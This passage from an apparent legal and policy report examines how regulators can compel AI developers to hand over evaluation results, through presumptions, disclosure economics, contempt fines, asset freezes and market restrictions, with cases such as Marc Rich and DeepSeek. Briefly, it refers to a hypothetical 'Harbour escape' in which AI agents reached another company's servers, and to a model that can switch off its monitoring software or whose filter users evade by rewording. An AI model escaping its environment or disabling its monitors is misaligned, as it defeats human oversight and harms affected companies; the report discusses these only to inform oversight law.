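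The European Union has a similar rule in its Foreign Subsidies Regulation, which allows the Commission to act when money from a non-EU government gives a company an unfair advantage in the EU. Under Article 16, the Commission may decide based on the facts available if a company withholds information, misleads the Commission or obstructs an inspection. If the company doesn't provide the information needed to judge whether a payment benefited it, the Commission may treat it as having benefited. The article states that the result may be worse for the company than if it had cooperated. An AI developer funded by a non-EU government could face this rule over its finances, but not over the safety of its models.

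### Claims over defective software

Directive 2024/2853, the EU's new law on liability for defective products, will let people harmed by software benefit from a default finding. It treats software, including AI systems, as a product, and applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026.

Suppose a home assistant made by the example developer deletes a customer's family photographs, and the customer sues. Under Article 9, she can ask the court to order the developer to disclose relevant evidence, such as logs and test results. She must first present enough facts and evidence to make her claim plausible. The court must limit disclosure to what is necessary and proportionate, and protect trade secrets. It can also require the developer to present the evidence in an understandable form, which would help if only a few engineers could read the logs.

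If the developer disobeys, Article 10 requires the court to presume that the assistant was defective. The customer still has to prove that she lost the photographs and that the defect caused the loss, although the court will also presume causation if the loss is typical of that kind of defect. Because the developer can rebut these presumptions with evidence, they are weaker than a fact taken as established under Rule 37, but they are stronger than an adverse inference, which a court may decline to draw.

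The directive wouldn't help much with the Harbour escape. Only individuals can claim under it, so the company whose servers the agents reached could not. It also applies to products that have been placed on the market, and a model that a developer has only tested internally hasn't been. In 2022 the Commission proposed a separate liability law for AI, under which courts would have presumed a company was at fault if it disobeyed an order to disclose evidence. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025.

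### Why silence can become costly

Economists have a theory of why firms might disclose bad information even when nobody forces them to. Sanford Grossman, in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (1981), and Paul Milgrom, in *Good News and Bad News* (1981), studied sellers who know more about their products than buyers do. The sellers can stay silent but can't lie successfully, because buyers can check whatever they disclose. If buyers are suspicious enough of silence, nearly every seller will disclose.

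Suppose many AI developers have each measured how dangerous their model is on a scale from 0 to 100 (most dangerous). The scores are spread evenly over the scale, and each developer wants the regulator to think its score is as low as possible. The regulator can't see the scores of developers that stay silent, so it treats each one as having the average score of the silent group.

If every developer is silent, the regulator judges them all at the average score, 50. A developer with a score of 30 would do better to disclose it, and so would every other developer below 50. Once they have disclosed, the developers still silent have scores between 50 and 100, so the regulator judges them at 75. A developer with a score of 60 was better off silent when the regulator assumed 50, but now it gains by disclosing.

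| Round | Scores of silent developers | Regulator judges them at | Scores that now gain by disclosing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 to 100 | 50 | 0 to 50 |
| 2 | 50 to 100 | 75 | 50 to 75 |
| 3 | 75 to 100 | 87.5 | 75 to 87.5 |
| 4 | 87.5 to 100 | 93.75 | 87.5 to 93.75 |

The silent group halves in each round, and after ten rounds only developers with scores above 99.9 are still silent. In the theory, developers foresee this and disclose immediately. Only a developer with a score of exactly 100 has nothing to gain by disclosing.

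The process depends on how suspicious the regulator is. If the regulator kept rating silent developers at 50, half of them would never disclose. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (2021), by Ginger Zhe Jin, Michael Luca and Daniel Martin, reports an experiment in which one player saw a secret number and decided whether to reveal it, and another player guessed the number. When the first player stayed silent, the second tended to guess too favourably, so players with bad numbers could gain by hiding them. Regulators know more about their field than players in an experiment do, but they may be reluctant to accuse a firm on the basis of silence. A law that specifies what they should presume would reduce that reluctance.

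### When some firms still stay silent

Disclosure may itself be expensive, for example because a leaked evaluation would give rivals useful information. Suppose disclosing costs each developer c points, so that a developer with a score of 70 and a cost of 10 is as badly off as if the regulator had judged it at 80. Let t be the score above which developers stay silent. The regulator judges them at the average of their scores, (t + 100)/2. A developer exactly at t doesn't mind whether it discloses, so

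t + c = (t + 100)/2

and therefore

t = 100 − 2c

If disclosure hurts a developer as much as being judged 10 points more dangerous, developers above 80 stay silent and the regulator judges them all at 90. If it hurts as much as 50 points or more, nobody discloses. A regulator can reduce this harm by reading sensitive files on the developer's premises. It can also presume the worst and judge every silent developer at 100. With a harm of 10 points, only developers above 90 would then stay silent, but the regulator would overestimate the danger of almost all of them.

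The theory also fails if the regulator can't check the claims, because every developer could then announce a score of 5, whatever its real score. Even a true score can mislead if a developer runs ten versions of a test and shows the regulator only the most reassuring result. The regulator therefore needs the raw records or access to the model, as well as a list of every test the developer ran.

Finally, a developer may have no score to disclose because it never ran the test. Suppose this is true of 25 out of 100 developers, and the regulator can't tell which. The regulator's best guess for these developers' scores is 50. The other developers then stay silent if their scores are above about 67. There are 25 of these, with an average score of about 83. The regulator judges the whole silent group at the average of 50 and 83, which is about 67, so a developer with a higher score gains by being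 grouped with those that never ran the test.

More generally, if a share q of developers has no score, the others stay silent above

t = 100/(1 + √q)

Even a few untested models make it possible for the developers of many dangerous ones to hide their results. If only 1% of developers have no score, every developer with a score above about 91 can hide. Presuming the worst would push these developers to disclose, but it would also punish those that never ran the test. It would be better to require every developer to run it and to treat failure to do so as a separate breach, so that not having tested a model is no longer a useful excuse.

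### A withheld test of a dangerous model

Suppose the example developer tests a new model's ability to break into company networks, sells the model in the EU, and then refuses the Commission's demand for the test results. If the law allowed default findings of every strength, the Commission could presume the following.

| Strength of the finding | What the Commission could presume | What it would still have to show |
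|---|---|---|
| Adverse inference | The results were worse than the developer's public statements suggest. | Other evidence that the model is dangerous |
| Fact taken as established | The model can break into a defended network without human help. | That the developer's safeguards are too weak for such a model |
| Judgment on the whole case | The developer broke its duty to assess and reduce the risk. | Only the facts that determine the size of the penalty |

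The AI Act doesn't give the European Commission a general power to make these findings about a general-purpose model, but the Commission's implementing regulation contains a few narrower rules. In proceedings that could lead to a fine, a provider has at least 21 days to respond to the preliminary findings, and the Commission may ignore anything that arrives late, including evidence in the provider's favour. The Commission can reopen a case that it closed on the basis of incomplete or misleading information. It can also order urgent interim measures on a preliminary finding of a breach, but it needs some evidence for that finding.

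The Commission could treat the developer's refusal as one piece of evidence among others. But EU courts apply the presumption of innocence when they review competition fines, and would probably do the same for fines under the AI Act. The Commission would then have to prove the breach, and the refusal alone is unlikely to be enough.

However, the Commission may not need to know the results to find a breach. Article 53 of the Act requires providers to document their testing and evaluation results and give this documentation to the AI Office on request. Article 55 also requires providers of models with systemic risk to evaluate them. A developer that withholds its results is disobeying the request, and one that has no results has probably broken its duty to test the model. The Commission could fine the developer in either case, without presuming anything about what the model can do.

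The Act already presumes that a model has capabilities that create systemic risk if its developer used more than 10²⁵ calculations to train it. The developer can try to show that its model is an exception. This presumption depends on the amount of computation rather than on a developer's silence, but it shows that EU legislators are willing to make a developer prove that its model is less dangerous than it looks.

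American regulators would need to start a case first. If the FTC sued the developer for falsely claiming that its model couldn't help hackers, a judge could treat it as established that the withheld tests contradicted the claim. The FTC's own administrative judges have similar powers in cases before them. Neither court orders nor the FTC's rules would help a regulator decide, before a model's release, which safeguards the model needed. The regulator couldn't refuse the model a licence either, because there is no federal licence for AI models.

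A legislature that wanted to give an AI regulator this power could borrow from the bauxite and trade cases. The regulator would first demand a specific evaluation. If the developer missed the deadline, the regulator would send a written warning stating the exact fact it intended to presume, and give the developer a last chance to send the results or prove that it couldn't. The regulator could then presume the fact until the developer disclosed the evaluation. It would be safest to use the presumption only to decide which safeguards the model needs, because a large fine based directly on it would look like punishment without proof.

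### A decision, but no knowledge of the model

A default finding lets the regulator decide, but the regulator still learns nothing about the model. This is a smaller problem in trade cases, where Commerce needs a duty rate and can choose one from its files. An AI regulator usually wants the evaluation because it needs to know what could go wrong.

Suppose the Commission presumes that the developer's model can break into company networks, and requires a filter that blocks requests for help with hacking. The withheld evaluation might show that this filter is inadequate, because the model can also switch off the software that monitors it or because users can get past the filter by simply rewording their requests. Without the evaluation, the Commission also couldn't warn hospitals or banks about a weakness in their software that the model had found during the test.

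The developers with the most to hide may be the ones that stay silent. In the example where disclosure carries a 10-point burden, the regulator treats every silent developer as if its model scored 90, including one whose model scored 99. That developer gets milder treatment than if it disclosed the score, and the regulator may think it has dealt with the problem. The regulator could avoid this by presuming the worst possible result, but it might then require very expensive safeguards for a model that didn't need them.

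The objection is weaker against threatening a default finding than against making one. A developer whose results are better than what the regulator would presume has a reason to send them, and the regulator can then make its decision with the information it wanted. The threat won't work on every developer, so the regulator should keep demanding the evaluation after it has made the finding. The Commission could also evaluate the model itself under Article 92 and compare the results with its presumption, but it would need the developer to give it access.

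## Restraining assets

A default finding lets a regulator act without the records it asked for, but it may still need them. A daily fine only presses the firm to produce them if the firm expects to pay. Freezing or seizing the firm's property can serve three purposes:

- collecting fines that the firm already owes
- keeping property within reach in case the firm owes something later
- pressing the firm for information by holding its property until it answers

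Courts accept collection most readily and pressure least readily.

| Purpose | United States | England | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collecting fines | Yes, once a court has turned them into a judgment debt | Yes, once a court has confirmed the debt | Yes, through national authorities |
| Keeping property within reach | Only for some claims, or where a statute allows it | Yes, if there is a real risk that the firm will move it | Only under the national law of the country concerned |
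| Pressing for information | Rarely, and only after the firm disobeys a court | Yes, by sequestration after contempt | The AI Act gives the Commission no such power |

Collecting a fine can be slow. In the LaRouche case, the daily fine started on 2 April 1985, and by 22 April the judge had entered a judgment of $70,000 for the first seven days. The committee appealed, and according to the Justice Department's brief, the appeals court upheld that judgment in July 1986.

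### The Marc Rich case

Marc Rich & Co. was a Swiss commodities trader with forty branches in thirty countries but no office in the United States, where it did business through a wholly owned subsidiary in New York. In March 1982 a grand jury was investigating whether the subsidiary had evaded tax by shifting at least $20 million of its 1980 income to the Swiss parent. The subsidiary handed over its records of crude oil deals under subpoena. On 15 April the grand jury subpoenaed similar records from the parent, which refused, arguing that American courts had no power over it and that Swiss law forbade it to comply.

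Judge Leonard Sand rejected both arguments in August. On 13 September 1982 he set a fine of $50,000 a day, but it did not start while the company appealed. A federal appeals court upheld the fine in May 1983 (Van Graafeiland, 1983, *In the Matter of a Grand Jury Subpoena Directed to Marc Rich*). The court thought the amount reasonable given the company's size and the sums passing between parent and subsidiary. In 1980 the subsidiary had bought $345 million of crude oil from its parent and lost more than $110 million reselling oil to American customers.

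The company began paying that summer. Rich and his partner, Pincus Green, also sold the New York subsidiary to other officers of the firm, who renamed it Clarendon. Time magazine put the sale in early August, though other accounts put it in June. If the sale had worked, the parent would no longer have owned the American business that the government could most easily seize.

When the judge found out, he threatened to freeze $55 million of the company's American assets, equal to three years of the daily fine. According to later reports, the court did freeze some of Clarendon's bank accounts. In August 1983 the company agreed to produce the documents, dropped a pending appeal and promised never again to use Swiss law as an excuse. The judge made this agreement part of his order.

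Three days after the company promised the documents, according to Time, customs officers stopped a Swissair jet about to take off from New York and found two steamer trunks full of them. Rich's lawyer, Jack Quinn, told a committee of the U.S. House of Representatives in 2001 that lawyers in Switzerland were going to check the papers for privilege. Martin Auerbach, one of the prosecutors, replied that the company had said only that it was more convenient for its lawyers to read them in Switzerland.

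The Swiss government then made the company's promise much harder to keep by ordering it not to comply and seizing documents on 13 August 1983, 22 November 1983 and 9 February 1984. The company asked the judge to end the fines because it could no longer obey. He said he would end them if it filed sworn statements that compliance was impossible, but it never did.

Oakes (1984), in *In re Marc Rich & Co., A.G.*, upheld the judge's refusal to end the fines. The company had promised not to rely on Swiss law, and Oakes thought the promise also covered orders from the Swiss authorities. But because a fine can't make a company hand over papers it no longer has, he told the judge to hold a hearing on whether the Swiss government now held everything that was missing. Switzerland had offered to supply documents if the United States applied under the Swiss law on assistance in criminal cases.

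Auerbach told the House committee that the contempt fines came to $21 million, or $50,000 a day for 420 days. Rich's companies also paid the government $150 million in 1984. The Los Angeles Times' *Rich’s Pardon Handled Badly, Former Justice Official Says* puts the total at more than $200 million in fines, penalties and back taxes. Rich and Green stayed in Switzerland and never stood trial, and President Clinton pardoned them in 2001.

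Auerbach said that the prosecutors got "tons and tons of documents" but that the company had preferred paying the fines to producing some of the rest. According to Time, government lawyers believed that the papers the Swiss had seized would prove twice as much tax evasion as the government had charged.

The threatened freeze got a promise from the company when several weeks of fines had not. But the Supreme Court had also recently refused to hear the company's case, which left it fewer ways to resist. The judge had no control over the files in Zug, however much of the company's money he could reach in New York. An AI regulator could face the same problem with logs stored abroad. It could reduce the risk by asking a judge to order the developer, at the start of the dispute, to place an encrypted copy with the court. Nobody would read the copy until the judge had ruled on the objections, and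 the developer could still comply if the logs were later seized abroad.

### Witnesses who stay abroad

A federal statute, 28 U.S.C. 1783, allows American courts to subpoena a US national or resident who is in a foreign country. If the witness ignores the subpoena, section 1784 allows the court to order the witness to explain why and, in the same order, to have the witness's property in the United States seized as security for any fine it later imposes. If the court finds the witness in contempt after a hearing, it can fine the witness up to $100,000 and sell the property to collect the fine.

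The Supreme Court upheld an earlier version of this law in *Blackmer v. United States* (1932). Harry Blackmer, an oil executive living in France, had twice ignored subpoenas to testify in a criminal trial over the Teapot Dome bribery scandal. A court fined him $30,000 for each refusal and ordered the sale of property it had already seized. He argued that the seizure took his property without due process of law. The Supreme Court disagreed, because as a citizen he still had a duty to testify, and because he had received notice and a chance to be heard before the lower court decided whether to fine him. Until then, that court was holding the property only as security.

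Seizure works only if the property is still there. On 27 February 1957 an American consul in Mexico City served grand jury subpoenas on Alfred and Martha Stern, an American couple living there. They didn't appear on 14 March, and the same day a judge ordered the seizure of up to $100,000 of property from each of them. In May another judge held them in contempt and fined them $25,000 each. Officials found nothing to seize. According to the government's sworn statement in the Second Circuit's *Matter of the Issuance of a Subpœna to Alfred K. Stern* (1957), the Sterns had sold more than $500,000 of American assets between 28 February and 24 April.

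The Sterns moved to Czechoslovakia in July. Their lawyer didn't deny that they had sold the assets, and the appeals court called the Sterns' conduct a "studied, and successful attempt" to leave the court powerless. The court still controlled their appeal, so it said it would dismiss the appeal unless they deposited the fines and costs, or posted a bond for them, within 60 days.

The law may not have covered the Sterns. In *United States v. Thompson* (1963), the same appeals court reversed a contempt judgment against another American abroad who had ignored a grand jury subpoena. According to the note *Federal Criminal Procedure* in the Michigan Law Review, the court held that a citizen abroad could be subpoenaed only for an actual criminal trial. Congress widened the statute in 1964. In 1975 Van Graafeiland affirmed a contempt finding against Victor Danenza, an American in Milan who had ignored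 a grand jury subpoena.

This statute would add little pressure on a large AI developer, which earns $100,000 in less than three minutes. It might matter more to a researcher who moved abroad and kept a house or savings in the United States. The statute doesn't mention foreign companies, and Marc Rich's company argued that American courts therefore couldn't subpoena one. Van Graafeiland replied that the government had served this subpoena in New York. A regulator that can serve a foreign developer's American subsidiary may not need the statute.

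Judges have also restrained a witness's assets without relying on section 1784. Rodolfo Arambulo, a Philippine citizen, was a senior officer of a Los Angeles bank. In 1987 a grand jury wanted to question him about money that associates of former Philippine president Ferdinand Marcos were suspected of embezzling. Prosecutors told his lawyer that they would seek immunity for him, but he left the country and missed two dates to testify. According to the Justice Department's *Rodolfo T. Arambulo, Petitioner v. United States of America*, a judge fined him $50,000 for his "past transgression" plus $5,000 for each further day. The judge also barred him and his representatives from disposing of any of his assets in the United States.

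An appeals court suspended the fines that month. Two days later, the judge amended the order so that Arambulo would owe the $50,000 only if he failed to appear by 6 October, with the daily fine running after that. This turned a punishment for the past into a coercive sanction. The appeals court upheld the amended fine, but Arambulo had challenged only the fine and the closed hearing, not the restraint on his assets. The case therefore shows that a judge has combined a daily fine with a restraint, but it is weak authority for doing so.

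### Freezing assets before a judgment

A regulator often wants to freeze a firm's assets before the firm owes anything, because the firm may move them once it expects a fine. American law makes this difficult. In *Grupo Mexicano v. Alliance Bond Fund* (1999), American investment funds had lent money to a Mexican construction company that stopped paying. The company was using its remaining assets to pay its Mexican creditors first. A judge ordered it to keep some of those assets until he decided the funds' claim.

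The Supreme Court ruled five to four that he had no power to do this. The funds wanted ordinary damages and had no claim to any particular asset. In 1789 American federal courts inherited the powers of English courts of equity, which would not have frozen a debtor's property in such a case. Justice Ginsburg argued in dissent that debtors can now move money abroad much faster than in 1789, so courts need a remedy that keeps up. Her argument is even stronger for an AI developer, which can copy some of its most valuable property to another country over the internet.

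The ruling leaves several exceptions, including one for equitable claims, in which a claimant asks for something like the defendant's wrongful profits rather than ordinary damages. In *Gucci v. Bank of China*, luxury brands accused internet sellers of counterfeiting their handbags and asked for the sellers' profits. The appeals court held that a judge could freeze the sellers' assets before trial (Livingston, 2014). A demand for information isn't a claim to profits, so a regulator couldn't use this exception just because a firm had failed to answer.

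A statute can also authorise a freeze. The Federal Debt Collection Procedures Act lets the US government ask a court to seize a debtor's property before judgment if it has reason to believe the debtor is about to move or hide that property. The government must show that the debt is probably valid, so a regulator could use this law more easily once contempt fines had started to build up. The FTC used to freeze money in many consumer protection cases while it sought refunds for customers. That became harder in 2021, when the Supreme Court ruled in *AMG Capital v. FTC* that the statute behind many of those cases didn't allow the FTC to recover money.

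*Grupo Mexicano* may also limit contempt sanctions less than it appears to. The Supreme Court decided what a creditor can get before winning a case, not what a judge can do to someone who disobeys an order. English courts of equity historically took property from people who disobeyed them, so the Court's historical test could support a restraint on a firm in contempt. The Court hasn't ruled on that argument.

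### Banks and other third parties

Freezing a bank account requires the bank's cooperation. In the Gucci case, the judge needed jurisdiction only over the sellers to freeze their assets. A bank that knew of the order could be liable for helping the sellers break it, but a court would need jurisdiction over the bank to punish it.

Bank of China had four branches in the United States and more than 10,000 in China. It said Chinese law barred it from freezing accounts in China on a foreign court's orders. After it handed over some account records, Chinese regulators gave it a severe warning. The American judge still held it in contempt for withholding other records and fined it $75,000, plus $10,000 for each day it continued to refuse. Livingston reversed these penalties and told the judge to consider whether he had jurisdiction over the bank and, if so, whether respect for Chinese law should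 limit his orders.

A later counterfeiting case shows how much money a firm can move in the meantime. An investment firm that had taken over Nike's claim against some counterfeiters sought a $150 million penalty from Chinese banks, claiming that they had let the counterfeiters transfer more than $32 million after learning of a worldwide asset freeze, according to the law firm Orrick (2021). In *Next Investments, LLC v. Bank of China* (2021), the Second Circuit refused to hold the banks in contempt. Nobody had tried to enforce the freeze against them before seeking the penalty, and it was doubtful that the freeze reached accounts in China, partly because New York law treats a bank's branches as separate entities for this purpose.

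A regulator that wants to freeze a developer's money should therefore name the banks and branches and promptly ask each bank whether it will comply. If a bank says it can't, the regulator can ask the judge for a ruling while there is still money in the account.

### English freezing orders and sequestration

Unlike the court in *Grupo Mexicano*, English courts have been willing to freeze a defendant's assets before trial since the *Mareva* case in 1975. The claimant must have a good arguable case, and there must be a real risk that the defendant will put the assets out of reach. The order can cover assets worldwide. Claimants usually apply without telling the defendant, because a warning would give the defendant time to move the assets, but they must tell the judge about any facts that count against their own case.

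Several safeguards limit the harm. The order normally covers only the amount of the claim, and the defendant can still pay ordinary business expenses and legal fees. The claimant usually has to promise to compensate the defendant if the order turns out to be wrong, although courts often don't require this of a regulator enforcing the law. The defendant must also disclose its assets, which helps a regulator find the money but not information about a safety test.

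A freezing order is meant to protect a future judgment, and English judges don't let claimants use it just to pressure a defendant. A regulator that had sent only an information demand would probably fail to get one, because it couldn't yet point to any money the firm was likely to owe. It would have a better chance after imposing a fine, if it could show that the firm was moving assets abroad.

Sequestration is openly meant to pressure people into obeying court orders. If a person or company disobeys one, the court can appoint sequestrators, often accountants, to take control of their property until they obey. During the miners' strike of 1984, a judge fined the National Union of Mineworkers £200,000 for contempt and, when it didn't pay, ordered the sequestration of its assets. The union had already moved millions of pounds abroad, so the sequestrators had to pursue the money through foreign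 banks and courts.

Sequestration might harm a developer's customers less than a freeze would, because sequestrators could keep paying for electricity and computing. But they would need to understand the business quickly, and a judge would want strong reasons for giving outsiders control of a large company's money over missing logs.

American federal courts have a similar power. Under Rule 70 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, they can seize or sequester a party's property to compel it to perform a specific act that a judgment requires. A final order to deliver the Harbour logs to the FTC is arguably such a judgment, but the FTC would have to persuade a court of that, and a daily fine is the more familiar request.

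### Brazil's freeze of Starlink's accounts

In August 2024 Alexandre de Moraes, a judge on Brazil's Supreme Court, froze Starlink's Brazilian bank accounts over fines against X. Starlink is the satellite internet service run by Elon Musk's company SpaceX, and X is Musk's social network. X had refused orders to block certain users. It had also closed its Brazilian office and lacked the legal representative in the country that Brazilian law required. The dispute did not involve a demand for information.

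Moraes treated X and Starlink as parts of one economic group under Musk's control. Starlink objected that it was a separate company and had received no hearing before the freeze. The objection has some merit, because SpaceX, Starlink's owner, had other shareholders with no say in what X did. To justify taking one company's property for another's debt, a court would need evidence that the two shared control or money.

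In September Moraes had about 18 million reais, or $3.3 million, transferred to the government from the accounts of X and Starlink, more than half of it from Starlink. He then lifted the freeze. X obeyed his other orders only after he had also blocked its platform throughout Brazil, so the freeze let the government collect the fines but probably wasn't what made X comply.

### What a court could restrain at an AI developer

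Suppose the example developer is in contempt of an American court for withholding the Harbour logs. It owes $30 million in fines, the daily fine has reached its limit of $2.74 million, and the next hearing is 60 days away. By then it will owe another $164 million. To secure both sums, a judge would have to restrain about $194 million of its assets, or three and a half days of its turnover.

A freeze of this size would work mainly by making payment more certain. A developer that gains $1 million a day from secrecy will withhold the logs if it sees only a 25% chance of having to pay a fine of this size. If the freeze raises that chance to 95%, the fine's expected cost becomes $2.6 million a day, which is more than the developer gains from secrecy.

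Losing the use of the money adds little pressure. At 5% interest a year, $194 million earns about $27,000 a day, far less than the $1 million the developer gains from secrecy. A judge could increase the pressure by freezing all the developer's accounts, but the developer might then be unable to pay its staff and computing suppliers. If the suppliers stopped serving it, hospitals and businesses that use its models could lose access within weeks.

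The harm also depends on the type of asset.

| Asset | Possible restraint | Pressure on the developer | Harm to customers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank balances | Banks hold a fixed sum | Low if it has other cash | Low, unless it can't pay suppliers |
| Receivables (money that customers owe) | Customers or app stores pay the court | Rises as income stops arriving | Paperwork and a risk of paying twice |
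| Shares in subsidiaries | The developer can't sell them | High just before a sale or stock market listing | Usually none |
| Data centres | The developer can't sell them or borrow against them | Moderate if it needs loans | None while they keep running |
| Model weights | The developer can't transfer or delete them | Low if it can still use them | None while it can still run the model |

A ban on selling shares could have stopped Marc Rich's company from selling its New York subsidiary. A judge could require an AI developer to give two weeks' notice of any sale, which would allow the regulator time to object without blocking ordinary business.

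Seizing a data centre would be much more harmful than forbidding its sale. Many developers rent their computers from cloud companies, which also serve other customers in the same buildings. Even where the developer owns the chips, a bank that lent it the money to buy them may have first claim on them. A court that shut the machines down would hurt people who had nothing to do with the missing logs, and might destroy evidence stored there.

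Model weights are the hardest asset to restrain. A court can't take them away by seizing one copy, because the developer may have others. It could hardly sell them to collect a fine, because the buyer would get a possibly dangerous model. A seized copy would also need very strong protection against theft. An order to stop using the weights would put pressure on the developer, but it would restrict the developer's product more than its property. A narrower order could forbid the developer to delete the weights or move them out of the country, so that evaluators could still test the model if the regulator won.

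To get the Harbour logs, a judge could begin by freezing $194 million in the developer's bank accounts, while still letting it pay wages and suppliers. If the accounts held too little, the judge could extend the order to receivables. Once the developer delivered the logs, the judge would release everything except the amount the developer already owed in fines.

The same order would do less against a foreign laboratory. The court could intercept payments for subscriptions the laboratory sold through an American app store, even if the laboratory had no office or bank account in the United States. But if the laboratory gave its model away and earned nothing in the United States, the court would have no property to restrain.

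## Restricting access to the market

A foreign firm with no property in a country may still want to sell there, and a regulator can make its access to customers depend on whether it provides the requested information. The regulator doesn't have to find the firm's money or bring its managers before a judge, because it can order local companies that the firm relies on, such as a bank, an app store or a payment processor, to stop serving it. These companies have staff and property that the regulator can reach, and little reason to risk either to protect another firm's secrets.

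Losing a market can also cost much more than a fine. If a quarter of the example developer's turnover came from the EU, it would lose about €13.7 million in revenue for each day it couldn't sell there. That is five times the highest daily penalty the AI Office can impose over an AI system, and unlike a penalty, the loss doesn't have to be collected. But a firm that sells little in a country would lose little revenue by leaving.

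### How American law reaches foreign banks

Banks all over the world need to make payments in dollars, and many foreign banks do so through correspondent accounts, which they hold at American banks. Since 2001, the US Treasury Secretary and the Attorney General have been able to subpoena any foreign bank with such an account, even if it has no American branch. Congress strengthened this power in the Anti-Money Laundering Act of 2020.

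The current law, set out in OpenJurist's *31 U.S.C. § 5318*, deals with many of the problems that regulators have with firms abroad:

- Delivery: The American bank must keep on file the name of a US resident who can accept the subpoena for the foreign bank.
- Records abroad: The subpoena can cover any account at the foreign bank, wherever the bank keeps the records.
- Secrecy laws: A conflict with a foreign secrecy law can't be a court's only reason for cancelling or narrowing the subpoena.
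- Daily penalty: The agency that issued the subpoena can charge the foreign bank up to $50,000 for each day it doesn't comply. After 60 days, the government can ask a court for more.
- Collection: The government can take unpaid penalties from the correspondent account.
- Closure: If the government gives written notice that the foreign bank has not complied, or has lost its challenge in court, the American bank must close the account within ten business days.

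An American bank that keeps the account open may owe up to $25,000 a day, according to FFIEC's *Assessing Compliance with BSA Regulatory Requirements*, a manual for bank examiners. The foreign bank can't sue the American bank for closing the account.

The 2001 version of the law threatened banks with closure but set no daily penalty. Faruqui, Liu and Moustafa (2021), in *The Long Arm of U.S. Law*, call closure a financial "death penalty" and expect the government to be very reluctant to use it on a bank with close ties to the American economy. The daily penalty added later is the kind of intermediate sanction that Ayres and Braithwaite recommended.

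Honest Swiss and French banks may have to choose between breaking their own countries' secrecy laws and risking their American accounts, as Meyohas (2024) describes in *An Impossible Choice for Foreign Banks*.

### The case of the three Chinese banks

In 2017 American prosecutors suspected Mingzheng, a Hong Kong company, of laundering millions of dollars for a North Korean state bank to help pay for nuclear weapons. Mingzheng had accounts at three Chinese banks. Court papers concealed the banks' names, but according to Bloomberg Law's *Contempt Against Chinese Banks in N.K. Sanctions Case Is Upheld* (2019), they appear to be China Merchants Bank, Bank of Communications and Shanghai Pudong Development Bank. All three said they were not under investigation.

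That December the government subpoenaed the three banks' records on Mingzheng from 2012 to 2017. Two had American branches and received ordinary grand jury subpoenas. The third had only a correspondent account, so the government used its special power over foreign banks, and so only that bank risked losing its account under this law.

The banks replied that Chinese law let them hand over the records only if the United States requested them under its legal assistance agreement with China. China's Ministry of Justice promised the court that it would handle such a request promptly. But Tatel wrote in *In re Sealed*, the appeals court's opinion in the case, that the United States had made 50 requests for bank records in the previous decade and that China had sent no records in response to 35 of them. The US government considered most of the other 15 responses inadequate or late.

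Prosecutors went to court in November 2018, after two unsuccessful trips to China. In March 2019 Judge Howell ordered the banks to comply by the 28th. She accepted that they had acted in good faith, but doubted that China would severely punish banks it partly owned. None complied, and on 10 April she held them in contempt, fined each $50,000 a day and warned that she might increase the fines (*In re Grand Jury Investigation of Possible Violations*).

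The fines would start only if the banks lost their appeal. One bank asked that the fines not start until it had exhausted every possible appeal, and that they end when the grand jury's term did. Howell refused to delay the fines that long, because the grand jury's term could then have ended without the bank paying anything.

The appeals court upheld the contempt orders on 30 July 2019. Tatel took the conflict with Chinese law seriously, but thought that national security and the poor record of the legal assistance agreement outweighed it. The bank without a branch argued that a court in Washington had no power over it because its American account was in New York, but Tatel held that its connections with the whole country counted.

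The government did get records, and Faruqui and colleagues write that information in them led to an indictment over $2.5 billion in alleged sanctions violations, fraud and money laundering. Liu had authorised the subpoena to the bank without a branch, and Faruqui had argued the case for the government, so both know the case well but are not neutral. Faruqui and colleagues don't say which banks supplied the records or whether any bank paid a fine.

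It is hard to tell which threat worked. A fine of $50,000 a day is tiny for a large bank, and Freshfields' *Banks face difficult decisions on compliance with US subpoenas* (August 2019) reported that the government had not tried to close any of the banks' accounts. But the banks' share prices fell sharply after the appeals court's opinion, and Chinese banks started to revise their plans for losing access to dollars. This suggests that the threat of closure frightened investors and other banks, but doesn't prove that the threat persuaded the three banks in the case.

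The dispute lasted 19 months, during which the banks owed nothing. Under the 2020 law, a bank that held out for that long could owe about $29 million, and the government could take the money from its American account.

### Italy's order against DeepSeek

Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, restricted an AI developer's business two days after asking it questions. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a chatbot app that quickly became popular around the world. On 28 January the Garante asked the two companies behind the app what personal data they collected, from where, why and on what legal basis, and whether they stored it in China. It also asked what data they had used to train their models and how they had informed people whose data they had taken from the web. It gave them 20 days to answer.

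DeepSeek replied that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. The Garante found this completely inadequate. On 30 January, 18 days before the deadline, it ordered DeepSeek to stop processing Italian users' data at once and opened an investigation. A chatbot can't answer people without processing what they type, so the order in effect barred DeepSeek from serving Italians.

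The Garante waited only two days, but waiting another 18 would probably not have changed DeepSeek's position, because DeepSeek had denied that it needed to answer at all and hadn't asked for more time. The Garante also had evidence besides the reply. Italians had been able to download the app, and according to DeepSeek's own privacy policy, it stored users' data in China. The case therefore doesn't show that a regulator can restrict a firm just for refusing to answer.

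The order had mixed results. The app had disappeared from Apple's and Google's Italian stores the day before, but people in Italy could still use the chatbot's website. In June 2025 Italy's competition and consumer authority opened a separate case over the chatbot's weak warnings that its answers might be false. DeepSeek did respond to that authority by offering clearer warnings, and the authority closed the case in January 2026.

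South Korea's data protection authority got more cooperation from the same company. In February 2025 DeepSeek suspended new downloads there on the authority's advice, appointed a local representative and admitted that it had paid too little attention to Korean privacy law. The authority found that DeepSeek had sent users' prompts to another Chinese company without their consent. Downloads resumed in late April, after DeepSeek had changed its privacy policy. The Korean measure was milder because existing users could keep the app and DeepSeek knew what it had to do to resume downloads.

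### British orders to payment companies and internet providers

Britain's Online Safety Act lets Ofcom ask a court for two kinds of order against companies that a website depends on. A service restriction order can make payment companies and advertising networks stop working with the site. An access restriction order can make internet providers block the site or app stores remove its app.

Ofcom reserves these orders for the most serious cases, and the firm must still be breaking its duties under the Act. Answering an information demand is one of those duties, so a firm that kept refusing could in principle face an order. The court would also have to consider whether the order was a proportionate way to prevent harm to people in Britain. Proportionality would be easier to show for a site that spreads dangerous material than for one that merely hasn't reported its revenue.

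It is unclear whether a court has ever made such an order. Ofcom's July 2026 explanation of these powers gives no example. An overseas suicide forum was an obvious candidate, but it blocked British visitors itself, and Ofcom announced that month that this was the most the Act could achieve. Ofcom's *UK children protected from more high-risk sites* reports that seven other harmful sites also blocked British visitors after Ofcom contacted them. Ofcom accepts such a block as an alternative to safety measures.

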